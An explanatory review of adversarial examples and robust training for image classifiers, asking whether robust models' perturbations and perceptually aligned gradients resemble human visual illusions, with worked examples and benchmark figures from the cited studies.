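# Do adversarially robust vision models fail in ways humans recognize as illusions?

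## Adversarial examples, robust training and visual illusions

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels such as "cat" or "truck" to pictures. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large numbers of labelled photographs. They do well on photographs like those they learned from, but someone who knows a network's inner workings can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that no viewer notices, and the network will label it a gibbon. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They can train networks to resist such alterations, with partial success. People can often recognize something in the changes that still fool these more resistant networks, which suggests a comparison with visual illusions, in which people see something other than what is in front of them.

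### From pixels to an attack

The network receives a digital photograph as a list of numbers giving the brightness of red, green and blue at every pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Images from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, usually enter a network at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Image files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255. Researchers mostly rescale this range to 0 to 1, so a step of 1 becomes 1/255.

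The network feeds these numbers through many layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's output and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The last layer produces one score per class, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

```
p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / (sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k)
```

Here x is the image, c is a class and z_c is that class's score. Scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck become probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, usually −ln p(correct class | x), which is close to 0 when the correct class has a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls.

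Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction of change that lowers the loss. The same calculation, with the weights fixed and the picture free to vary, gives the input gradient, which has one number for each pixel value, positive where brightening would raise a chosen output and negative where darkening would. An attacker who has the weights can compute it exactly. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody can do this for a human viewer, because nobody has that kind of access to a brain.

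An attack also needs a limit, or the attacker could swap the cat for a dog. The perturbation budget, written ε, caps the size of the change, and a norm is the rule for measuring that size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change of +3, −8 and +5 steps to three values has an L-infinity size of 8 steps, or 8/255, and an L2 size of √(9 + 64 + 25) ≈ 9.9 steps, or about 0.039. The same L2 budget can allow very different changes to a picture. On a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 0.5 allows a change of half the full brightness range to one value, or of about 2.3 steps to each of the 3,072 values.

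The attacker's best move also depends on the norm. Suppose the gradient for three values is (0.5, −1, 0.25) and the budget is 0.1. Under L-infinity, the attacker moves each value by the full 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign, and the output rises by roughly 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.175. Under L2, the attacker moves the values along the gradient, by about (0.044, −0.087, 0.022), and the output rises by about 0.115.

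These gains are small with three values, but they add up across a whole picture. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture has a gradient of size 0.05 for the gap between the dog score and the cat score. Changing every value by eight steps in the direction that favors dog shifts the gap by 3,072 × 8/255 × 0.05 ≈ 4.8, which multiplies the odds of dog against cat by more than a hundred. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically shift the gap by about 0.09. This near-linear account is one of several explanations for adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists others, including the idea that networks rely on features that predict the label well but are easily disrupted by small changes.

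Real networks are not linear, so attackers usually proceed in small steps. They compute the gradient, change the image slightly, trim any change that exceeds the budget, and repeat. In an untargeted attack, they raise the loss on the correct class until any other class scores higher. In a targeted attack, they choose the class beforehand and minimise −ln p(target class | x). Elsayed and colleagues used targeted attacks with a fixed L-infinity budget to make their networks classify cats as dogs and dogs as cats.

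Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that they fool networks other than the one used to make them. They can transfer across architectures and training sets, and even from a neural network to a decision tree. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimising a perturbation to fool five networks at once made it more likely to fool an arbitrary sixth. An attacker therefore does not always need the target network's weights. Transfer also lets researchers attack a human viewer, by building the perturbation on networks and then showing it to a person.

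Elsayed and colleagues adopt Ian Goodfellow and co-authors' definition of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err. This definition does not require the change to be invisible or people to disagree with the model. If it required either, no adversarial example could fool a person, and the experiment would have nothing to test.

### Training a network to resist

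The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which puts adversarial examples into the training process itself. An ordinary model learns weights w that make the loss L small on average over training pairs of an image x and its label y. A robust model learns weights that make the worst case small:

```
minimise over w:   average over (x, y) of  [ maximum of L(w, x + δ, y)  over all δ with size(δ) ≤ ε ]
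```

Training alternates between the inner maximization, which searches for an attack, and the outer minimization, which adjusts the weights to resist it. For each batch of photographs, the training program runs a few attack steps against the current weights, computes the loss on the altered pictures with their original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Then it attacks the new weights. No one can solve the inner maximization exactly for a large network, so the robustness that the formula seems to guarantee depends on how strong the attack used in training is.

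Measuring robustness has the same difficulty. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers cannot try every perturbation, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that none of those attacks causes the model to misclassify. As Salvatore and colleagues note, the result is an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it.

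*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) set up a public leaderboard to make such figures comparable. The leaderboard scores every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers the score if someone finds a stronger attack. For example, one model's score fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when perturbations transferred from a different network were added to the test. The leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or leave the attacker no usable gradient, since these often obstruct the attack without making the model much more robust.

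The leaderboard's best figures, with an ordinary model for comparison, are these:

| Test set and budget | Ordinary model, unaltered images | Ordinary model, under attack | Best robust model, unaltered images | Best robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 94.78% | 0% | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.52% | 0% | 78.62% | 59.68% |

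The top row dates from April 2026 and the other two from August 2025. The 73.71% score is from a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, whose training data included 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a different model as the most robust, at 75.28%, but that is the model's AutoAttack score, and a further attack has since lowered it to 73.10%. Scores have improved, but progress is slowing. The best-known early model, from 2018, scores 44.04% on the same test, the best 2023 model scores 71.07%, and no entry is newer than 2024.

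Robust models tend to be less accurate on unaltered pictures than comparable ordinary models. The table doesn't show this because its robust models are larger or had more training data than the ordinary ones beside them. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. Across the study's four benchmarks, the robust ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. Because robust and ordinary models usually make different numbers of mistakes, a fair test of which model's mistakes are more like people's has to allow for that difference.

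"Robust" also has a narrow meaning here, because adversarial training directly provides resistance only to small changes under one norm. Heavy fog is a larger change. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on CIFAR-10 pictures covered with heavy artificial fog, the ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three robust models got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

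Even the best model misclassifies more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images, either as they are or after a perturbation within the budget. The perturbations are interesting because the input gradients of robust models tend to look to people like features of the class they point towards, a property researchers call perceptually aligned gradients.

### What counts as a visual illusion

A visual illusion is a percept that differs systematically from what is physically there and usually persists even when the viewer knows it is wrong. This definition excludes random errors and mistakes that disappear once someone points them out.

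The Müller-Lyer illusion, which Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889, meets both. Two lines have the same length, but the one whose fins spread outwards past its tips looks longer than the one whose fins fold back over it like arrowheads. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, recount the philosopher Jerry Fodor's point that a person who has watched someone measure the lines still sees one as longer. They also describe how the anthropologist W.H.R. Rivers measured the effect in 1901. He gave people a device like a sliding box lid and asked them to adjust the lines until they looked equal. The remaining difference in true length was the size of the illusion. That size varies from person to person, and researchers still disagree about how much culture affects it.

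In brightness illusions, as in the geometric Müller-Lyer illusion, the surroundings distort the judgement of a simple quantity. One example is simultaneous contrast, in which the same grey patch looks light on a black background and dark on a white one. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2013) found in *Effect of stimulus width on simultaneous contrast* that the effect weakens along a logarithmic curve as the patch gets wider. The output of a simple filter, which subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the image from a lightly blurred one, matched that curve well.

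Illusory contours are edges that people see where the picture has none. The usual example is the Kanizsa square, which consists of four dark discs, each with a quarter cut out, arranged so that the cuts face one another. As *Development of the Visual Analysis of Form and Contour* describes, viewers typically see a square lying in front of four whole discs, although the space between the discs is blank. Monkeys, mice, fish and insects also respond to such contours. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* calls illusions of this sort "rational mistakes in sensory inference". Objects often hide parts of other objects, so a partly hidden disc is a good guess.

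In motion illusions, a still picture seems to move. The rings of the Rotating Snakes figure, for example, appear to turn continuously. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attributes this effect to the order of light and dark in the pattern together with tiny involuntary eye movements. A classifier that takes one fixed image has no eye movements and no output for motion, so testing this illusion requires a different kind of network, such as one trained on video.

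Not all vision scientists accept the concept of an illusion. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, argues that the word has no coherent definition and that most so-called illusions are either the normal working of the visual system or the result of impoverished pictures. Todorović (2020), in *What Are Visual Illusions?*, reviews the criticisms and concludes that a reformulated notion survives them. The label matters little for a comparison with networks, which needs a measurable departure from the physical facts that grows and shrinks under known conditions. The Müller-Lyer and simultaneous-contrast effects meet that requirement under either view.

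A harder problem is deciding what the "physical facts" are in an adversarial image. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a ruler can measure them. But when someone adds faint dog-like texture to a photograph of a cat and a viewer answers "dog", the viewer may be misperceiving a cat or may be correctly detecting the added texture. Elsayed and colleagues define the right answer as the label people gave the original photograph, assuming that a small change leaves the true class the same. They chose a change small enough that a person with unlimited time would still give that label. This is reasonable, but the assumption becomes less secure as the changes get larger.

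### Three questions that can come apart

To ask whether robust models fail as people do is to ask at least three things, each with its own kind of experiment.

- Do changes that fool robust models also change what people see? Here researchers build perturbations on a network, show them to people and record whether the answers shift towards the class the attacker chose.
- Do models show the illusions that people have? Here the picture is a classic figure, and the researcher looks for the human distortion in a network's output or internal activity.
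- Do models and people err on the same images? No attack is needed for this. Both label the same set of pictures, and a statistic called error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

A model can match people in one of these ways without matching them in another. People and a network might mislabel the same dark, cluttered photographs just because those photographs are hard, yet react to quite different perturbations. A robust model's perturbations might push human viewers towards "dog" while the same model does not respond to the illusory edges between the discs of a Kanizsa square. The blur-and-subtract filter that Shi and colleagues used closely follows the human contrast illusion across patch widths, but it has no classes, so an attacker has no label to change.

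## Why the gradients of robust models look like objects

Displayed as a picture, an ordinary model's input gradient looks like static, while a robust model's often traces the object in the photograph. Repeatedly changing the photograph along a robust model's gradient towards another class produces an image that seems to belong to that class. Most research on why this happens has analysed models without human participants.

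### How researchers found the effect

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and a simplified ImageNet with classes merged into broad groups such as "dog" and "insect". The only processing was rescaling and clipping for display. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object, while the ordinary networks' gradients had no pattern that a person could make out. Tsipras and colleagues cite an earlier hint of this from Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised large gradients during training and found that attacks on digits then produced pictures resembling the target digit.

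They also attacked the networks with budgets far larger than those used in training. On the simplified ImageNet, they trained with an L2 budget of 1 and attacked with a budget of 40. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, a budget of 1 moves each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps, and a budget of 40 moves each by about 26. Attacks of that size on ordinary networks left a grainy copy of the original photograph, but on robust networks they produced pictures that could often pass for members of another class.

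A year later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to generate pictures. They started with a random image that had the typical colours and layout of a chosen class, then changed it step by step to raise the classifier's score for that class. With small variations, the same procedure filled in missing regions, sharpened enlarged photographs, and turned horses into zebras and hand-drawn sketches into something like photographs. The robust classifier used for the ImageNet pictures labelled only 45% of images correctly, so a model does not need to be very accurate for its gradients to look like objects.

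Both studies used adversarial training, which left open whether the effect came from that procedure or from robustness in general. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested a different defence called randomized smoothing. It takes a network f, adds random noise to the picture many times, and averages the outputs:

```
smoothed f(x) = average of f(x + noise)
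noise: normally distributed, standard deviation σ at every pixel value
```

Two slightly different pictures have almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so the averaged output cannot differ much between them. If the leading class is far enough ahead, no L2 perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. Adversarial training alone gives no such guarantee. In practice, people estimate the average from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

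Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network trained on noisy photographs, with σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. They averaged its gradients over 20 noisy copies at each step and again allowed a budget of 40. The altered photographs took on features of the target class, as they had with adversarial training, and the effect has since been called perceptually aligned gradients, after the paper's title. The images often lacked overall coherence. One image of a "solar dish", for example, contained several overlapping dishes. A larger σ tended to produce a single object, while a smaller one scattered features of the class around the frame.

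The effect also appears in models that are barely robust. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained CIFAR-10 models with L-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The model with the smallest budget classified 90.95% of unaltered pictures correctly, about the same as the ordinary model. Its accuracy fell to 34.33% under an attack of 4/255 and to 4.53% under one of 8/255. Its gradients still looked much like the photographs, and large attacks on it still turned pictures of cats into pictures of dogs, and frogs into deer.

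### What judging by eye can establish

In all of these studies, the researchers themselves judged that the pictures looked like dogs or solar dishes, and they knew which class they had aimed for. Both Santurkar and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues chose their examples at random rather than showing the best of a large batch. But a reader who sees "solar dish" printed beside a picture will find a solar dish in it more easily than someone who has to name it unprompted. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) acknowledge in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that alignment is a qualitative trait and that the field had no metric for it.

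Researchers have used the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for different observations. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that some mean the gradient highlights the object already in the photograph, while others mean that following the gradient for many steps adds a new object. Highlighting is weaker evidence that a model recognises what people recognise, since a simple edge detector also produces sensible outlines. Srinivas and colleagues cite earlier work in which some methods for explaining a network's decisions produced striking pictures that did not depend on the network's behaviour at all.

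Using another network to score the pictures can also mislead. Santurkar and colleagues scored their generated ImageNet pictures with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier labels the pictures confidently and the labels vary. They got 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, the leading image generator of the time. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, with 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Their explanation is that the generated pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks, so the scoring classifier may be confident for reasons that have little to do with how the pictures look.

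Tsipras and colleagues note that the large perturbations they allow can change an image's true class. When a cat has been altered that much, someone who calls it a dog is right. Agreement with the researchers, even from every viewer who did not know the target class, would therefore not make these pictures illusions.

### One strong feature against 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why robust training changes what a network relies on. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of features. With 10,000 weak features, it looks like this:

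```
x_1             =  y with probability 0.95, otherwise −y
x_2 ... x_10001 =  0.03·y + noise   (normal, variance 1, independent)
```

The first feature is strong, and a classifier that copies it is right 95% of the time. Each weak feature has noise more than 30 times larger than its signal, so its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging the 10,000 weak features leaves the signal at 0.03 and shrinks the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The signal is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

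Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06. Moving each weak feature by 0.06 against the label changes its mean from 0.03·y to −0.03·y. The average of the weak features is still three standard deviations from zero, but on the wrong side. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94, so its sign stays the same.

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy when each feature can shift by 0.06 |
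|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of all 10,000 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |

As with small changes to the pixels of a photograph, each shift disappears in the noise, but all 10,000 push the same way.

A linear classifier shows why robust training then abandons the weak features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and takes the sign. The margin is that sum times the true label. The classifier is right when the margin is positive, and training increases it. A weak feature with a positive weight w adds 0.03w to the margin on average, but the attacker can subtract 0.06w by shifting that feature, which leaves −0.03w plus noise. In the worst case, then, any weight on a weak feature does harm, and the best weight is zero. The strong feature adds 0.95w − 0.05w = 0.9w on average, and still contributes 0.84w after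 the attacker subtracts 0.06w. In general, a feature is worth using only if its average agreement with the label is larger than the attacker's budget.

Tsipras and colleagues prove a version of this for support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier. The proof assumes slightly stronger weak features, with a mean of at least 0.04 when there are 10,000 of them. Ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% with one. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, and accuracy is 95% with or without an attack.

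They also prove that no classifier can avoid the trade-off on these data. If a classifier mislabels a share δ of unaltered examples, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate without attack can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate. To be right more than 95% of the time, a classifier must sometimes follow the weak features when they conflict with the strong one, and the attacker can make the weak features look exactly as they would under the opposite label.

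In a linear classifier, the input gradient of the sum is the list of weights. The ordinary classifier's gradient is therefore spread thinly over 10,000 features, while the robust classifier's gradient is nonzero only at the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues found much the same pattern on real images of the digits 5 and 7. An ordinary linear classifier put weight even on pixels barely correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one put none on pixels below a certain correlation. When they trained an ordinary classifier on only the best-correlated pixels, it resisted attacks better than the adversarially trained one did.

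This mathematics does not show that the strong feature is one people see. Tsipras and colleagues argue separately that, because the budget contains changes people ignore, a network trained to ignore them too should be closer to human vision. This is reasonable, but two observers can ignore the same changes and still rely on different things. For example, a background colour that correlates with the label also survives small changes. Santurkar and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained L-infinity robust classifiers to tell horses from zebras. The task was so easy that the models could rely on the background, and the procedure for turning horses into zebras then did not transform the animals properly.

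### Changes that lead away from natural images

Srinivas and colleagues explain alignment by the geometry of natural images. Random pixel values almost never look like anything, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Some changes to a photograph of a cat produce another plausible photograph, as when the cat turns its head or the light dims, but almost all other changes produce pictures that no camera would take. The set of plausible photographs forms a thin, curved surface, which mathematicians call a manifold. Changes along the surface are on-manifold, and changes perpendicular to it are off-manifold.

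Any gradient g at a photograph splits into two perpendicular parts, one on-manifold and one off-manifold. If the photographs near a CIFAR-10 image varied in 20 independent directions out of 3,072, a randomly chosen gradient would have only about 0.7% of its squared length on the manifold, so it would look like static. For a gradient to look like part of a photograph, nearly all of its off-manifold part must be removed.

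The paper's first theorem states that this is the same thing as being robust to off-manifold noise. For very small random noise, a model's output changes by roughly the gradient times the noise, which gives:

```
average squared change from off-manifold noise     |g_off|²
----------------------------------------------  =  --------
average squared change from all noise                |g|²
```

If the on-manifold part of the gradient has length 3 and the off-manifold part has length 1, both ratios are 1/(9 + 1) = 10%. For tiny noise, one ratio is close to a restatement of the other. Experiments could disprove two other claims, that robust training removes the off-manifold part and that what remains looks meaningful to people.

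Srinivas and colleagues argue informally for the claim about training. One way to make a model robust is to penalize the squared length of its gradient. This penalty treats all directions alike, whereas the effect on the ordinary loss depends on the direction. A model has to respond to on-manifold changes to tell cats from dogs, so shrinking that part of the gradient makes it less accurate. Off-manifold changes never occur in the training photographs, so shrinking that part doesn't reduce accuracy. The penalty should therefore remove off-manifold sensitivity first. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the weak features do carry information about the label, so giving them up reduces accuracy. Both may well happen in real networks.

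An ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its accuracy, according to a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts. For this reason, the 2026 paper uses an adversarially trained classifier to steer generated images towards a class. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) also relies on robust networks, and it attributes the tendency of their gradients to follow natural images to off-manifold robustness.

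Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, such as a cat, and a distractor, such as a background unrelated to the label. They prove that the best possible classifier, one with perfect knowledge of how each class produces images, has gradients that lie entirely in the signal. They hypothesize that people find gradients meaningful exactly when the gradients lie there. To test part of this, they added a letter "A" as a distractor to pictures of digits. Relative to noise on the digit, noise on the letter affected a robust network much less than an ordinary one. The division does not always work, because with many varied classes the background often predicts the label, and then the image contains no distractor.

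Their main experiment trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust methods, at strengths from almost nothing to far too much. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them, and measured how much each classifier's output changed under noise along the manifold and perpendicular to it. To measure alignment without relying on their own eyes, they compared the gradients with those of a diffusion model. This is an image generator that learns which way to change a noisy picture to make it more like a real one. They found three regimes:

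- **Weak robustness.** The models are accurate but more sensitive to off-manifold than to on-manifold changes. Their gradients look like noise.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Off-manifold sensitivity has dropped and on-manifold sensitivity has hardly changed. The models are still fairly accurate, and their gradients are closest to those of the diffusion model. ("Bayes" refers to the best possible classifier.)
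- **Excessive robustness.** On-manifold sensitivity drops as well. Accuracy falls steeply, and the gradients become less like the diffusion model's again.

The same sequence appeared with all the training methods shown, and the late decline also appeared on a smaller version of ImageNet. So more robustness does not always bring a model closer to people. An excessively robust model does not respond to differences that people use to tell a cat from a dog, and a leaderboard based only on robust accuracy does not separate this kind of resistance from the useful kind.

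The alignment measure still depends on neural networks. A diffusion model stands in for the best possible classifier, and the similarity between gradients is scored using the internal activity of AlexNet, an early image classifier. That score has matched human judgements of similarity well in earlier tests, but Srinivas and colleagues did not ask people about gradients. They also say they have no rigorous proof that robust training must lead to off-manifold robustness.

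### Training for the gradients instead of the robustness

If robust training produces aligned gradients, training for aligned gradients might produce robustness. Ganz and colleagues tested this without using any adversarial examples in training. They added a second term to the ordinary loss:

```
total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum over classes c of [1 − cosine(gradient for c, target direction for c)])
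```

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the added term is small when the model's gradient for each class points in the chosen direction. Choosing that direction is difficult because nobody has a list of correct gradients. Ganz and colleagues tried three crude options, which pointed from the current picture towards an arbitrary photograph of the class, the average of all its photographs, or its most similar photograph. They also tried a more principled option that used a diffusion model. They took the direction that makes a picture more like a real picture of class c and subtracted the direction that makes it more like a real picture of any kind. By Bayes' rule, the difference is the direction that most increases the probability of class c.

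With a standard network called ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they got these results:

| Training method | Unaltered images | Under attack, L2 0.5 | Under attack, L-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Towards one photograph per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Towards the most similar photograph | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
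| Directions from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Every version made the model far more robust than ordinary training did, and raising λ improved both the look of the gradients and the model's robustness. The size of the gain depended on the network. With a vision transformer, training with the three crude options gave only 14% to 15% accuracy under the L2 attack, while training with the diffusion model's directions gave 61.02%, compared with 42.99% for L2 adversarial training. Adding the same term to an existing form of adversarial training also raised its robust accuracy, from 43.54% to 45.78% in the L-infinity test.

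It is less clear whether directions towards a photograph helped because they look meaningful to people. These directions are also broad and smooth, whereas attacks on ordinary models rely on fine-grained patterns. Training a gradient to follow any smooth direction might remove some of those patterns. A control with directions that are equally smooth but meaningless to people would help separate the two explanations.

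A 2024 defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, is also a clear case of aligned gradients without much robustness. It makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Large attacks on it produced recognisable features of the target class, and it scored well under AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained it from the published code and measured 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its random noise and unusual rule for combining predictions gave attackers misleading gradients, so they then built attacks specifically for this defence. They computed attacks on a version that averaged the predictions, transferred them to the real one, and averaged over the noise.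 With further adjustments, these attacks reduced accuracy to about 11%.

Those figures come from 100 test images in a corrected version of the study. Fort had found a bug in the original attack that allowed perturbations larger than the budget. Some of the successful perturbations, but not all, were still easy to interpret, including one that turned a cat into a dog. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients are not a trustworthy sign of robustness, and mention an earlier defence, ME-Net, with the same combination of properties. These findings and the barely robust models of Aggarwal and colleagues show that the connection between gradients and robustness is looser than the results of Ganz and colleagues suggest. Aligned gradients tend to come with robustness, and training for them can increase it, but people cannot tell how robust a model is by looking at its gradients.

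### How much of image space a robust model rules out

Most of these pictures began as photographs, or as random images with the colours and layout of the target class, so some of their natural look was there from the start. Salvatore and colleagues removed that help. They define a model's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible pictures to which the model gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sample it as follows:

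1. Fill a picture with random values between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of ln p(class | x) and move the picture a step along it.
3. Bring any value that has left the range back to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 0.9.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over. Statisticians can describe a cloud of points by its variance along a set of perpendicular directions, λ₁ to λ_D, where D is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The participation ratio combines these variances into one number:

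```
participation ratio = (λ_1 + λ_2 + ... + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + ... + λ_D²)
```

If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3²/3 = 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 12²/102 ≈ 1.4, because most of the spread is in one direction.

Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 models and found that higher robust accuracy went with fewer dimensions. The participation ratio was about 3,060 for the ordinary model, which is nearly the maximum, about 250 for the most robust models, and about 10 for natural photographs of a single class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave lower numbers but a similar ordering.

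The ordinary model's figure is close to that of pure uniform noise. A million samples of such noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, since a finite sample always falls slightly short of 3,072. The ordinary model's samples are therefore almost indistinguishable from the noise they started as. A tiny change to any random picture is enough to make the model confident that it shows a cat, and another tiny change is enough for a truck. Robust models require much larger changes. For the classes with the fewest dimensions, the squared distance from the starting noise was about 600, or roughly 0.44 of the full brightness range for a typical pixel value. By comparison, the average squared distance between two unrelated random pictures is 512.

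This offers a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. If the set of "cat" pictures extends in nearly every direction, every picture is close to some member of it, including every photograph of a dog. In a simplified calculation, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the set with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and found that its squared distance from a random point dropped from about 500 to about 50 as its dimension rose to the maximum. When they started the procedure from photographs instead of noise, the distances were slightly smaller but followed the same pattern across models. They think no model can become fully robust until its perceptual manifolds have about as few dimensions as human ones. Their evidence is a correlation across existing models and the simplified calculation, so the next test would be to reduce the dimensions directly and see whether robustness improves.

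The comparison with people is also less direct than it appears. The figure of 10 describes only photographs in a dataset, but people would also confidently recognise a cat in a drawing, in unusual colours or in a photograph with visible grain. No one has sampled the full set of pictures that people would call a cat, which must be larger than the set of photographs. It plainly excludes static, though, while the ordinary model's set includes it.

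Salvatore and colleagues also displayed samples for all ten classes from four models, and most of them look like noise:

| Robust accuracy of the model | Classes with recognisable samples | Participation ratio for those classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | – |
| 43.21% | None | – |
| 60.04% | Dog, horse | 307 and 289 |
| 71.07% | Horse, dog, deer | 140, 133 and 80 |

In the model with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of the samples were recognisable, again in the researchers' own judgement. Earlier studies had found object-like gradients in models no more robust than this. The difference probably comes from the procedure. Those studies started from photographs or class-like images and continued until the budget ran out, whereas Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and stopped as soon as the model was confident.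 A robust model's gradient evidently develops structure already in a picture much more reliably than it creates structure from noise. Salvatore and colleagues also report statistics that don't depend on anyone's judgement. Broad patterns are much stronger than fine ones in natural images, and samples from robust models come closer to this balance than those from ordinary models, without reaching it. The main directions in which the samples vary match those of natural photographs only slightly better than chance.

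On ImageNet, robust models' samples began to show textures and parts of objects, while an ordinary model's samples looked like noise. Samples from CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, also looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues produced static that CLIP matched to "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as strongly as it matches typical photographs to simple captions, and the method worked just as well with a caption of random letters.

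Yet an ordinary CLIP model can also produce recognisable pictures with a different search method. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, build a picture as the sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel stretched over the whole frame to 224 by 224 pixels. They adjust all the layers together to match a caption, while randomly shifting the picture and adding noise. With three CLIP models and no robust training, this produced pictures of erupting volcanoes and Cambridge in winter. Changing the pixels directly, with the same kind of model, gave the usual static. Whether a picture is recognisable therefore depends on the search as well as the model, though with robust models, simply following the gradient often works. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models generated particularly poor pictures, for no obvious reason.

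## Do perturbations made against ordinary models sway people?

The researchers who saw dogs and solar dishes in the gradients of robust models already knew which class to look for. A fairer test shows perturbed pictures to viewers who do not know the target class and compares their answers with answers to pictures that contain an equally large but irrelevant change. Researchers first ran such tests with perturbations made against ordinary models. These perturbations mostly look like static. People's choices shifted in the direction the attackers intended, but usually by only a few percentage points.

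### A glimpse of an altered photograph

Elsayed and colleagues built their perturbations using ten ImageNet networks at once so that they would be more likely to transfer to people. They merged ImageNet's narrow classes into six familiar ones and arranged these in three pairs: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They perturbed each photograph to raise the ten networks' combined score for the other class in the pair, and kept only the pictures that fooled all ten.

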